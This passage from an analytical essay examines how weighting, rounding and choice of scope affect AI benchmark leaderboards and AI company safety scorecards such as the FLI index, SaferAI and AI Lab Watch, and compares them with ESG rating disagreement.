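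wᵢ²σᵢ² ÷ (w₁²σ₁² + … + wₖ²σₖ²)

where σ is the standard deviation. Testing contributes 0.5² × 20² = 100 and governance 0.5² × 5² = 6.25, so testing accounts for 94 per cent of the variance. The ranking is in practice a ranking on testing. To give the two equal influence, the publisher would have to put 20 per cent on testing and 80 per cent on governance, and readers who saw only those weights would probably conclude that the publisher didn't care much about testing.

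Correlation creates a similar gap. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration, all with the same spread. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, publications end up mattering least. The usual definition of an effective weight is

covariance of wᵢxᵢ with the total ÷ variance of the total

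and by that definition publications get 23 per cent and the other two 39 per cent each. A researcher on the dean's staff could fairly complain, although the published formula looks perfectly even.

The same thing happens in real rankings. Paruolo and colleagues prefer a related measure, the share of the total's variance that would disappear on average if one component were held fixed. These shares can add up to more than 1 when components are correlated. In the 2008 Times Higher Education university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a stated weight of 20 per cent and recruiters' opinion had 10 per cent. On their measure, recruiters' opinion scored 0.54 and the teacher ratio 0.20, so recruiters' opinion had more than twice the influence with half the stated weight. They also found that for most of the indices they studied, no set of positive weights could have given the components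 their stated importance, because the components were too correlated.

StoreBench's stated weights are 70, 20 and 10 per cent, but the effective weights calculated from the seven models' averages are about 87, 13 and 0. Continuity has an effective weight of 0 because all seven models scored 1.000 on it, though a model that abandoned the shop would still lose marks for it.

Stated weights are still useful to a company deciding what to improve, because they determine how large a gain in one sub-score offsets a loss in another. But a reader who wants to know why one company ranks above another needs the effective weights, which can't be calculated without the sub-scores. If a publisher releases only the stated weights, readers may become more confident without being better informed.

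Standardising the components first would remove the effect of unequal spread, but not of correlation. But the averages and spreads change between editions, so a company's total could fall because its rivals' scores changed. Like min-max scaling, standardising also magnifies trivial differences when all companies score nearly the same.

### Why some AI leaderboards move more than others

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) tested 10,000 random sets of weights on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a large capability leaderboard that ranks 4,576 models by their average score on six tests. The model that leads under equal weights lost first place in 38 per cent of the draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. The leader changed more often as the weights moved further from equal, from 12 per cent of cases with small changes to 19 per cent with moderate changes and 63 per cent with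 extreme ones. For someone who suspects that a publisher's secret weights are roughly equal, the 12 per cent figure is the most relevant.

This only appears to contradict Wilks. The six tests overlap heavily, with a single common factor accounting for 75.6 per cent of the variance and two of the tests having a correlation of 0.96. But a correlation across thousands of models mostly reflects the distance between weak models and strong ones, while first place depends on a handful of strong models with similar totals. Sha and Zhao also estimated that the six tests pick up about 1.4 separate abilities among upper-middling models and 2.5 among the strongest. The tests agree least among the strongest models, and about as little among the weakest. The overall leader ranked only 441st in mathematics, so a heavier weight on mathematics would help many models against it.

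In some groups of models, scores on different tests are negatively correlated. Among 188 mostly well-known models, scores on mathematics and on a reasoning test called MuSR had a correlation of −0.64, although across the whole leaderboard it was about +0.5. When two measures have a correlation r of −0.64, no positive weighting of them can have a correlation above √[(1 + r) ÷ 2], or about 0.42, with both. AI safety scores may well contain such pairs, for example how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones.

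In *Dual Exam* (2026), first place does not depend on the choice of weights, but the middle places do. The paper compares ten AI agents on 1,088 tasks in four domains, and its main index counts every task equally. Physical tasks, such as finding a valid route through a building, therefore carry 48 per cent of the weight, and scientific tasks carry 10 per cent. Route-finding alone carries 26 per cent, more than all the digital tasks together. The alternative version gives each domain a quarter of the weight. The domain scores below come from the benchmark's published category scores.

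| Agent | Physical | Digital | Social | Scientific | Total by task count | Total with equal domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Astra | 34.6 | 26.0 | 18.8 | 50.6 | 31.3 (1st) | 32.5 (1st) |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 23.3 | 11.8 | 13.6 | 42.2 | 20.7 (2nd) | 22.7 (3rd) |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 23.3 | 15.2 | 14.3 | 25.9 | 20.0 (4th) | 19.7 (6th) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 14.9 | 11.0 | 22.7 | 44.0 | 18.3 (6th) | 23.2 (2nd) |

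DeepSeek climbs from sixth to second. This is possible because only 2.4 points separate those places on the main index and the agents in between have very different strengths. DeepSeek trails Sol by 8.4 points on physical tasks and leads it by 9.1 on social ones, so each percentage point of weight moved from physical to social closes the gap by about 0.17 points. Moving 14 percentage points is enough to put DeepSeek ahead of Sol.

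Astra ranks first but doesn't dominate every agent, since some beat it on social tasks. Even so, if the other three domains shared the remaining weight equally, social tasks would need about 70 per cent of the total before any agent overtook it. Astra dominates Sol across the four domains, but within them Sol scores higher on manipulating objects (9.5 against 7.1) and slightly higher on health and medicine. Sol could therefore come out ahead if the weights within the domains were unusual enough.

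StoreBench's ranking barely changes when the weights do, because in nearly every pair of models one dominates the other. The Open LLM Leaderboard has thousands of entrants and many plausible winners, and Dual Exam has a clear winner above a tight group with uneven strengths. Whether a change in weights can reorder two entrants depends on how large the gap between them is compared with how much their strengths differ. The number of components doesn't explain why the three rankings behave differently.

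Other choices behind a score, such as which data to include, can affect a ranking more than the weights do. In *CogArena* (2026), by Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, four AI models took part in ten behavioural experiments through a web browser. Their ranking stayed the same under four sets of weights, including one that ignored both accuracy and whether the model finished. But many sessions ended early. When the team averaged only the sessions with enough data to measure behaviour, one model's score rose from 26.4 to 48.3 and the models in second, third and fourth place changed order.

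Sha and Zhao likewise conclude that the choice of tests affected their ranking more than the weights did. When they dropped one of the six tests, which almost completely duplicated another, the new ranking was very close to the old one by the usual statistic (0.946, where 1 means the same order). But the leader fell to fourth place, and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places.

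## Does the FLI ranking of AI companies survive other weights?

Most of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) ranking survives other weights. In the Summer 2026 edition, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take the first three places under any weighting of the six domains, and only a lopsided weighting could change their order. Meta's fourth place is also fairly secure. The places below Meta are much less certain, and only 0.01 points separate Z.ai from Alibaba Cloud. FLI has not published such a test, so the recalculations below are new and use its published grades.

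### From letters back to numbers

Since the Summer 2026 edition prints only letters for the domains, a recalculation has to start by converting them back to numbers on FLI's grade-point scale. Averaging those numbers should come close to the published totals. For Anthropic the sum is

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55

but the published total is 2.66.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Total from letters | Published total |
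|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.55 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 1.95 | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.05 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.45 | 0.65 |
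| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.12 | 0.33 |

All nine totals come out too low, as expected if FLI rounds down. The winter 2025 edition, which prints the domain scores next to the letters, confirms this. Google DeepMind's 2.68 for risk assessment became a C+, although a B- starts at 2.70. All 48 letters in that edition are consistent with rounding down, and equal-weight averages of the 48 scores reproduce all eight totals to within 0.01. Equal-weight averages of the summer 2025 scores also reproduce that edition's totals.

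Rounding down lowers the weakest companies' scores most, because an F covers everything from 0 to just under 0.7, while most other grades cover 0.3 or 0.4. Alibaba Cloud's letter grades are never below Z.ai's, and its governance grade is higher. Yet Z.ai has the higher total, so some of its F's must have been rounded down from higher scores.

Some of the headline results also depend on FLI's choice to round down, which is a normal way to grade. If FLI had rounded each total to the nearest grade, Anthropic would have a B- and OpenAI would have kept its C+. DeepSeek and xAI, which missed a D- by 0.05 points, would both have a D-, leaving Mistral as the only company with an F. The finding, repeated by Axios, that one company each from the US, China and Europe failed would then no longer hold. FLI's report is also inconsistent about OpenAI's score of 2.28, which is given a C+ in one place and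 a C in the table beneath.

### The first three places

When scores are rounded down to letters, a higher letter always means a higher score. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a better letter in every domain than Meta and the five companies below it. Each of the top three therefore scores higher than each of the other six in every domain, whatever the missing decimals are, so no set of domain weights could rank any of the six above any of the top three.

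Equal letters are less informative. By the Future of Life Institute's account, OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic on risk assessment despite their shared C+, and behind it in the other five domains. OpenAI could therefore come first if risk assessment counted for enough. Let d be the challenger's lead in one domain and L the leader's combined lead in the other five. If those five share the remaining weight equally, the challenger wins once its best domain has a weight above

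L ÷ (L + 5d)

The totals give Anthropic a net lead of 6 × (2.66 − 2.28) = 2.28 points over the six domains. OpenAI's lead in risk assessment must be under 0.4, the width of a C+. Even if it were 0.4, Anthropic's combined lead in the other five domains (L) would be 2.68, and risk assessment would need about 57 per cent of the total weight for OpenAI to draw level. If OpenAI's lead were 0.1, it would need about 83 per cent. Few people would defend either weight, given that FLI currently uses about 17 per cent.

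Google DeepMind could also be ahead of OpenAI on current harms or information sharing, where the two companies have the same letter grades. It too would need more than half of the weight on a single domain to take second place.

Anthropic's lead was even safer in winter, when it had the highest score in all six domains and would have come first under any weights. But a different aggregation rule could have changed second place. If FLI had ranked companies by their lowest domain score, Google DeepMind (1.15) would have beaten OpenAI (1.00). OpenAI would be ahead under the same rule using the summer letter grades.

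### The middle of the table

Meta's weak point is current harms, where it has a D- and both Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have a C-. If the other domains are weighted equally, the letter grades alone put Alibaba Cloud ahead of Meta once current harms makes up more than 39 per cent of the total weight, and Z.ai ahead at 44 per cent. But the published totals show that the letter grades understate some companies' scores more than others'. Across all the domain scores consistent with both the grades and the totals, the threshold for either company lies between 37 and 50 per cent.

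That is at least twice the current weight, but it isn't absurd. FLI describes current harms as the domain that covers demonstrated outcomes rather than commitments or processes. Someone choosing a chatbot for a school might well give that domain half the total weight. Someone worried about loss of control would probably give it much less, which would leave Meta fourth. Meta would also stay fourth if FLI dropped any one domain.

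Z.ai's lead over Alibaba Cloud for fifth place is too small to mean much. If a domain had three graders and one of them raised Alibaba Cloud from a D to a D+, its total would rise by 0.017, which is more than the printed gap. A small change in weights could also reverse the order. Alibaba Cloud leads on governance by an unknown amount. If that lead is 0.3 points, raising governance's weight from 17 to about 20 per cent would put Alibaba Cloud ahead.

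Leaving out current harms might lift xAI from seventh to fifth, depending on the exact score behind its F in that domain. Calculated from the letter grades, xAI's average over the other five domains is 0.54, against 0.48 for Alibaba Cloud and 0.34 for Z.ai, which would put it fifth. Calculated from the published totals, the average is 0.66 to 0.72 for Z.ai, 0.64 to 0.70 for Alibaba Cloud and 0.64 to 0.78 for xAI. If xAI's score for current harms is below about 0.3, it passes both companies. In winter that score was 0.57, and the same score again would leave the three almost level.

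Last place is not quite settled either. Mistral's letter grade is no higher than DeepSeek's in any domain, so by letter grades it is last or tied for last under any weights. But both companies got an F in four domains, and Mistral's underlying score could be higher in some of them.

### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

Meta's climb to fourth place and xAI's drop to seventh are both measured from the winter ranking, in which only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth. The winter scores are precise enough to recompute the ranking, leaving out one domain at a time.

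| Company | Winter 2025 score | Winter place | Winter places with one domain left out | Summer 2026 score | Summer place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 1.17 | 4th | 4th to 5th | 0.65 | 7th |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 5th | 4th to 6th | 0.88 | 5th |
| Meta | 1.10 | 6th | 4th to 8th | 1.32 | 4th |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 7th | 5th to 7th | 0.47 | 8th |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 8th | 7th to 8th | 0.87 | 6th |

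Meta would have ranked fourth in winter without the information-sharing domain and last without the safety frameworks domain, so we can conclude little from its starting rank of sixth. Its score then rose by 0.22 points, but it would have reached fourth place even if it had stayed at 1.10, because every company competing with it for that place fell below 0.9.

xAI's drop of 0.52 points is much larger than the winter gaps, and other domain weights would not explain it away. Survey participation might explain part of it. xAI answered FLI's survey in 2025 and skipped it in 2026, while Meta did the reverse. In winter, xAI had no public whistleblowing policy but described its internal arrangements in its survey response. In summer its governance score fell from 1.20 to below 0.7, and its information-sharing score from 2.20 to below 1.3. Meta's score for information sharing went from 0.85 to at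 least 1.3.

Reviewers in 2026 criticised xAI for more than missing survey answers, citing sexualised images of minors and "gaping holes" in its risk assessment. FLI could help readers separate missing answers from worse conduct by marking which evidence came only from the survey.

### Can readers compare one edition with the next?

The Future of Life Institute says that keeping its indicators largely stable lets it track companies over time. It kept 35 indicators from winter and added two to the current harms domain, one on serious incidents and one on military use. The change is modest, but the middle places in the ranking depend most on that domain. Meta's current harms score fell from 1.33 to below 1.0. One reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety, the kind of evidence the new incidents indicator covers. Without scores for each indicator, outsiders can't tell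 how much of the fall came from the two additions.

The changes between summer and winter 2025 were bigger. FLI moved lobbying from governance, where it was one of five indicators, to information sharing, where it was one of ten. If reviewers weighted indicators equally, the move cut lobbying from 3.3 to 1.7 per cent of the total. In the summer edition, FLI's reviewers had treated lobbying as a significant factor, which helped Anthropic and hurt OpenAI and Google DeepMind. After the move, Anthropic's governance score fell from 3.70 to 2.82, while OpenAI's rose from 1.70 to 2.54 and Google DeepMind's from 1.00 to 1.80.

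The move can't explain all of the change in the governance scores. Reviewers liked OpenAI's final corporate structure better than they had expected to, and Google DeepMind had disclosed more about its whistleblowing policy. Still, a reader who saw only the scores would probably attribute all of the change to the companies.

FLI also replaced some of the tests behind its "current harms" domain in the winter edition. It dropped two one-off robustness tests because it had no repeatable way to run them on newer models, and it added the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks. OpenAI's score in the domain fell from 3.00 to 1.77, which by itself took 0.2 points off its total. The drop again had other causes, including reviewers' concern about chatbots and suicide.

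The graders changed too. The Future of Life Institute's panel had six members in summer 2025, eight in winter and seven in summer 2026. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman served in winter but not the following summer, when Robert Trager joined. Of the eight companies graded in both the winter and summer 2026 editions, seven scored lower in the later one. Their practices may have got worse, and several did weaken earlier pledges, but a stricter panel would produce the same pattern. If four people graded each domain and one of them were replaced by someone who marked a full letter lower, every total would fall by 0.25 points, about as much as Z.ai's did.

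A stricter panel would lower every company's score but mostly preserve the ranking, so comparisons within an edition are more reliable than trends across editions. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 points, from a C+ to a C, and there is no good way to tell whether the company changed or the graders did. Averaging only the scores of the six reviewers who graded both editions would help, as would asking a new reviewer to regrade a few of the previous edition's sheets.

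### What the published grades can't settle

All of these tests change the weights between domains. They cannot change the weights inside a domain, which reviewers seem to apply unevenly. The Future of Life Institute says that reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, although it describes xAI and Mistral as actively seeking defence work. A fixed formula would have counted the indicator for all nine companies. Reviewers also disagreed about how to treat silence on governance. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that these companies had no reported retaliation cases.

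The number of graders is also unknown, but the winter scores are consistent with three. All eight current-harms scores that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) printed could be averages of three grades. Anthropic's 2.43, for instance, is 7.3 ÷ 3. Larger panels could also produce these scores, but three was the minimum that FLI allowed in winter, and its 2026 description of the method no longer mentions a minimum. With three graders, xAI's 0.57 could be two F's and a C-, or an F, a D- and a D. In the first case, xAI's score would depend entirely on one grader who disagreed with the other two.

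FLI could settle much of this without naming anyone, most simply by publishing the unrounded domain scores again, as it did in both 2025 editions. That would turn the ranges above into exact thresholds and show whether Mistral is behind DeepSeek in every domain.

FLI could also release a table with one row per grade, listing the reviewer's code, the domain, the company and the letter grade. With seven reviewers, six domains and nine companies, the table would have at most 378 rows. An outsider could then remove each reviewer's grades in turn and see which companies change rank. If FLI feared that readers would recognise a reviewer's opinions, it could give each reviewer a new code in each domain. Readers could still test whether the results in any domain depend on one reviewer, but not whether the same reviewer was strict in every domain.

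Neither release would reveal the weights within domains. To learn those, FLI would have to ask reviewers to grade each indicator separately, or at least to write down roughly how much each one counted.

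## Do rival safety scores agree, and are weights the reason when they do not?

Rival AI scorecards all put Anthropic first and mostly agree on which companies come next. But they have only five to seven companies in common, and some raters use each other's evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Weights explain some of the disagreements but not all. They could explain both places where the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and AI Lab Watch differed in July 2025, but they explain SaferAI's unusually high ranking of Meta less well. Researchers studying the much larger field of environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of companies found that weights were the smallest source of disagreement.

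### Ranking the same companies

The table compares three scorecards that were published or current in July 2025: SaferAI's ratings, the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, and the scores on AI Lab Watch (2025) as of 13 July.

| Company | SaferAI | FLI | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% (1st) | 2.64 (1st) | 27% (1st) |
| OpenAI | 33% (2nd) | 2.10 (2nd) | 17% (3rd) |
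| Google DeepMind | 20% (4th) | 1.76 (3rd) | 21% (2nd) |
| Meta | 22% (3rd) | 1.06 (5th) | 5% (4th) |
| xAI | 18% (5th) | 1.23 (4th) | 3% (5th) |

The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rho, which is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites. If there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of companies and d is the difference between a company's two ranks. SaferAI and FLI differ by two places on Meta and by one each on Google DeepMind and xAI, so Σd² is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and

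ρ = 1 − (6 × 6) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.70

A random ranking of the five companies would agree with SaferAI's at least this well about 12 per cent of the time, because 14 of the 120 possible orders do.

The next table repeats the calculation for other pairs and adds the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much AI companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the index's latest edition. Stelling and colleagues published SaferAI's 2026 ranking in March.

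| Rankings compared | Shared companies | Rho | Chance that a random order agrees as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI and FLI, both July 2025 | 5 | 0.70 | 12% |
| SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, both July 2025 | 5 | 0.70 | 12% |
| FLI and AI Lab Watch, both July 2025 | 6 | 0.89 | 2% |
| SaferAI (March 2026) and FLI (December 2025) | 5 | 0.70 | 12% |
| SaferAI (March 2026) and FLI (July 2026) | 5 | 0.90 | 4% |
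| Transparency index and FLI, both December 2025 | 7 | 0.71 | 4% |
| Transparency index (December 2025) and SaferAI (March 2026) | 6 | 0.54 | 15% |

All seven figures are positive, which is somewhat reassuring, but the same few raters and companies recur across the rows, so the rows are far from independent tests. The figures are also fragile. SaferAI's agreement with FLI rises from 0.70 to 0.90 between FLI's last two editions only because Meta overtook xAI on FLI's index, and in December just 0.07 points had separated them.

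Much of the agreement is about which companies belong in the top group. Suppose two raters agree that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best three of seven companies, but each orders the top three and the bottom four at random. Their rho would average 0.75, slightly above the 0.71 between FLI and the transparency index. So these two rankings support the claim that the top three are ahead, but they provide almost no evidence about the order within each group, such as whether DeepSeek is ahead of Alibaba.

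A rank correlation also ignores how high the scores are. FLI and AI Lab Watch both ranked Anthropic first, but FLI gave it a C+ in July 2025, which most people would read as a mediocre pass, while AI Lab Watch gave it 27 per cent.

Two raters can seem to disagree only because their scores come from different years. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Meta and OpenAI ranked highest in 2023 and lowest in 2025 among the six companies covered in all three editions. The rank correlation (rho) between the 2023 and 2025 orders for those six companies is −0.66. Companies changed what they disclosed between those editions, and Wan and colleagues also rewrote the list of indicators and set stricter standards for several. Comparing the 2023 edition with another rater's 2025 scorecard would therefore have shown a disagreement caused by differences in dates and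 methods.

### Agreement built on shared evidence

Agreement among AI safety raters is weaker evidence than it would be if they worked independently, because they mostly read the same company documents and some also rely on each other.

Safety raters draw on one another's work. SaferAI did the analysis for the safety frameworks domain, one of six, in the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, and the institute still drew on both SaferAI and AI Lab Watch for its 2026 edition. Stelling and colleagues also cite AI Lab Watch for the claim that xAI's Grok 4 model exceeded capability thresholds that were in the company's draft framework but not in the final version.

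If FLI dropped the safety frameworks domain from either its July 2025 or its July 2026 edition, its order of the five companies that SaferAI also rates would stay the same, whatever the exact scores behind the letter grades. This borrowed domain is the most obvious overlap between the two ratings, but it doesn't produce their agreement alone. The test can't rule out subtler influences, such as a reviewer reading SaferAI's criticism of a company and then marking that company down in other domains.

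A little algebra shows why the correlation can't settle the matter. Suppose each rater's score is the sum of the company's real quality, an error that both raters share and an error of the rater's own. If these are unrelated and have variances Q, S and P, the correlation between the two raters' scores is

(Q + S) ÷ (Q + S + P)

With Q = 40, S = 30 and P = 30, the correlation is 0.70. With Q = 0 and S = 70, it is still 0.70, although the scores contain no information about quality. A shared error could come from a company that writes excellent policies and ignores them, because every rater who relied on its documents would score it too high.

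The transparency index is the most independent of the four, since its team asks companies to prepare their own reports and gathers evidence itself when they decline. It still overlaps with FLI's index, because Wan and colleagues give points for disclosures about bug bounties, system prompts, outside risk evaluations and whistleblower protection, which FLI's indicators also cover. They also found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. A company willing to answer questionnaires could therefore rank higher on both indexes.

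That may help explain why xAI's rank differs most between the two indexes. xAI had answered FLI's survey when it came fourth on FLI's index in December 2025, but it supplied no report for the transparency index, where it came joint last. Without xAI, the rho between the two rankings would be 0.89 instead of 0.71.

### How researchers split the disagreement between ESG raters

Investors have had the same problem for longer with ESG ratings of companies, which often differ between the firms that sell them. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six raters and found that the correlations between their ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with a mean of 0.54. Credit ratings from the big agencies have correlations above 0.9.

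Two ESG raters can disagree because they cover different topics, assess the same topic differently, or give the topics different weights. Berg and colleagues call these differences scope, measurement and weight. To separate the three, they sorted the raters' 709 indicators into a common list of 64 categories, such as water use or labour practices. They then used each rater's own indicators to calculate companies' scores in each category.

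Not all the raters published usable weights, so Berg and colleagues estimated them by finding the non-negative weights that best reproduced each rater's overall ratings from its category scores. The fit was close for most raters, so outsiders with the category scores could approximate the formula fairly well.

With scores and weights in hand, they could divide up the gap between two raters' verdicts on a company. Call the raters A and B, with category scores a and b and weights u and v. Let w be a compromise set of weights, fitted to both raters together. The gap between their totals is then the sum of three parts:

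- Scope is what A's total gains from categories that only A covers, minus what B's gains from categories that only B covers.
- Measurement is Σw(a − b) over the shared categories, the gap that would remain if both raters used the same weights.
- Weight is Σ(u − w)a − Σ(v − w)b over the shared categories, the effect of each rater's departure from the compromise.

On average, measurement accounted for 56 per cent of the disagreement, scope for 38 per cent and weight for 6 per cent. Most of the disagreement would therefore have remained even if all six raters had agreed on weights for the topics they shared.

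The 6 per cent is easy to over-interpret. Leaving a topic out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, but Berg and colleagues count omissions under scope. A full list of a rater's weights would show which topics count for nothing, so it would tell readers about the 38 per cent due to scope as well as the 6. The low figure also fits Wilks's proof that the choice of weights matters little in totals with many correlated components, since the study used 64 categories. Weights can matter more in a scorecard with three or six components.

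Berg and colleagues also found signs of a halo effect. Raters with a good overall opinion of a company tended to give it higher marks in individual categories, even those that had little to do with the reason for that opinion. FLI's reviewers could be prone to this, because one expert may grade the same company in several domains. A halo effect would make a company's domain grades more alike, so rater bias would make the ranking look more robust to changes in weights.

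Hospital ratings show how much raters can disagree when their scope differs. *National Hospital Ratings Systems Share Few Common Scores* (Austin, Jha and colleagues, 2015) compared four US ratings, from U.S. News & World Report, Healthgrades, the Leapfrog Group and Consumer Reports. No hospital was a high performer on all four. Of the 844 hospitals that at least one rater called a high performer, only 10 per cent were also high performers on another rating. This is partly because the lists differed in length, and a short list can't match most of a long one. But the raters also defined a good hospital differently. Leapfrog looked at whether patients came to avoidable harm, while U.S. News looked for the best hospitals for unusually difficult cases.

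AI scores can differ in scope by at least as much. Artificial Analysis measures whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, and SaferAI reads policy documents. They share no indicators, so a company could lead one ranking and rank low in the other even if neither rater made a mistake.

### The same split for AI scorecards

Six AI companies are too few to estimate percentages like those of Berg and colleagues, but it is still possible to take two scorecards and change one thing at a time. FLI and AI Lab Watch are the best pair for this because their July 2025 scores are only days apart and both have published weights for their main components. Their rankings of six shared companies differ in two places. AI Lab Watch ranks Google DeepMind above OpenAI and Meta above xAI, and FLI reverses both pairs.

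AI Lab Watch and FLI differ first in what they cover. Two of AI Lab Watch's seven categories, risk assessment (27 per cent of the total) and sharing information about risks (8 per cent), each have a counterpart among FLI's domains. Three more, on planning, safety research and preventing models from scheming (faking good behaviour to gain power), together make up 41 per cent and roughly match FLI's existential safety domain. The other two, on preventing misuse and on security against theft, have no domain of their own at FLI. AI Lab Watch has no categories that match FLI's domains for current harms, safety frameworks and governance.

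The table shows only AI Lab Watch's scores on the shared topics, in per cent. The last two columns combine these scores, first using AI Lab Watch's own relative weights (roughly 35, 54 and 11 per cent) and then using equal weights, as FLI would.

| Company | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Information sharing | AI Lab Watch's proportions | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44 | 27 | 35 | 33.8 (1st) | 35.3 (1st) |
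| Google DeepMind | 29 | 27 | 13 | 26.3 (2nd) | 23.0 (3rd) |
| OpenAI | 32 | 14 | 32 | 22.1 (3rd) | 25.9 (2nd) |
| Meta | 1 | 11 | 0 | 6.1 (4th) | 3.9 (5th) |
| xAI | 1 | 1 | 28 | 3.9 (5th) | 10.0 (4th) |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2.0 (6th) | 1.3 (6th) |

Dropping the topics that AI Lab Watch and FLI do not both cover leaves AI Lab Watch's order unchanged. Giving the remaining topics equal weight, with the same marks, then produces FLI's order exactly. On this test, weights explain both differences in rank. The order changes because OpenAI and xAI do much better on information sharing than the rivals ranked next to them, and AI Lab Watch gives that topic very little weight.

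The result changes if the calculation starts from FLI's letter grades instead. Dropping the unshared domains is then enough to move Google DeepMind just ahead of OpenAI, by 1.80 points to 1.67. Applying AI Lab Watch's relative weights then puts Meta ahead of xAI, so scope accounts for the first difference and weights for the second. Rounding in the letter grades could change the result of either step, which makes this version the less reliable of the two.

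The grouping of topics also matters. If AI Lab Watch's seven categories were kept and only the weight of information sharing were raised, with the others shrunk in proportion, xAI would pass Meta at about 13 per cent and OpenAI would pass Google DeepMind at about 23 per cent. FLI's weight of 17 per cent would therefore reverse only xAI and Meta. Still, weights matter more here than the ESG study would suggest, because there are few components and the two raters differ only over companies with similar totals and very different strengths, whose order is most sensitive to weights.

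The two raters agree on rank but did not measure everything alike. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same B for information sharing, while AI Lab Watch gave them 32 and 13 per cent. Part of this difference comes from what each category covers, because FLI's also includes system prompts and voluntary agreements. When categories are broad, a difference in what raters look at can be mistaken for a difference in how they judge it.

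### Why SaferAI ranks Meta so high

SaferAI ranks Meta above Google DeepMind, while FLI, AI Lab Watch and the transparency index all rank Google DeepMind higher. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to scope. They grade only the commitments in a company's safety framework, while other assessments also count research and the reports that companies publish with their models. AI Lab Watch, for example, gives Google DeepMind 56 per cent for boosting safety research and Meta 28 per cent. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the assessments complement each other.

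Differences in scope explain only part of the disagreement. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) grades safety frameworks in a separate domain, organised under SaferAI's four headings. Comparing that domain with SaferAI's total removes most of the difference in scope, but the two raters still disagree. In December 2025, FLI's reviewers gave Google DeepMind's framework a C+ and Meta's a D+. By July 2026, the grades were C and C-. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead, with 21 per cent to Google DeepMind's 20. Meta published a new framework during this period, so the raters may not always have read the same text, but timing seems unlikely to explain all of the disagreement.

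Rival scores differ partly because some raters treat vague wording more strictly than others. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta the highest mark for risk modelling because its framework sets out concrete scenarios of how a catastrophe could happen. They marked Google DeepMind down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". A reviewer who cared less about wording and more about the range of risks covered could easily rank Google DeepMind above Meta, since it was the only company to address all four risk areas that SaferAI suggests.

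Different weights could also reverse SaferAI's order, but the change would have to be sizeable. Google DeepMind leads Meta on risk treatment, by 27 per cent to 20, and trails on the other three domains. It would draw level if risk treatment's weight rose from 25 per cent to about 34 per cent and the other three domains shared the rest equally. With the domain scores in SaferAI's detailed appendix, which differ slightly from those in its summary table, the weight would have to rise to 45 per cent.

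Nobody can separate measurement from weight in FLI's domain grades. A reviewer may have given Meta a D+ because its scenarios seemed poor, or because they seemed good but unimportant. Berg and colleagues could tell these apart in ESG ratings because they had scores for individual indicators. With only a domain grade, any weighting the reviewer did within the domain counts as measurement. A study of AI scorecards that copied the ESG method could therefore attribute only a small share of the disagreement to weights simply because most of the weighting was hidden within the domain grades.

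### Does more disclosure bring raters together?

*Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2022) found that ESG raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more, although one might expect disclosure to bring ratings closer together. The pattern held for the same companies over time and after disclosure became mandatory.

A plausible reason is that raters tend to treat missing disclosure the same way. If a company publishes nothing, they may all give it a zero or an industry average, whereas a long report gives them material they can interpret differently. AI scorecards show signs of this among the lowest-rated companies. DeepSeek got no more than 8 per cent in any of AI Lab Watch's categories in July 2025, and an F in four of FLI's six domains. The two raters may agree because they judge DeepSeek's safety similarly, or only because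 they handle missing evidence the same way.

Anthropic fits the pattern less well. It discloses a lot compared with the other largest AI companies, yet every rater here puts it ahead of the other companies in these comparisons. Wan and colleagues found that it discloses more than OpenAI, and that OpenAI discloses only two things Anthropic does not, its bug bounty and its policy on keeping and deleting data. Only very unusual weights could put OpenAI ahead on that index. However, a handful of companies is too few to test the ESG finding, and a company with a wide lead can stay first even if raters disagree considerably about its score.

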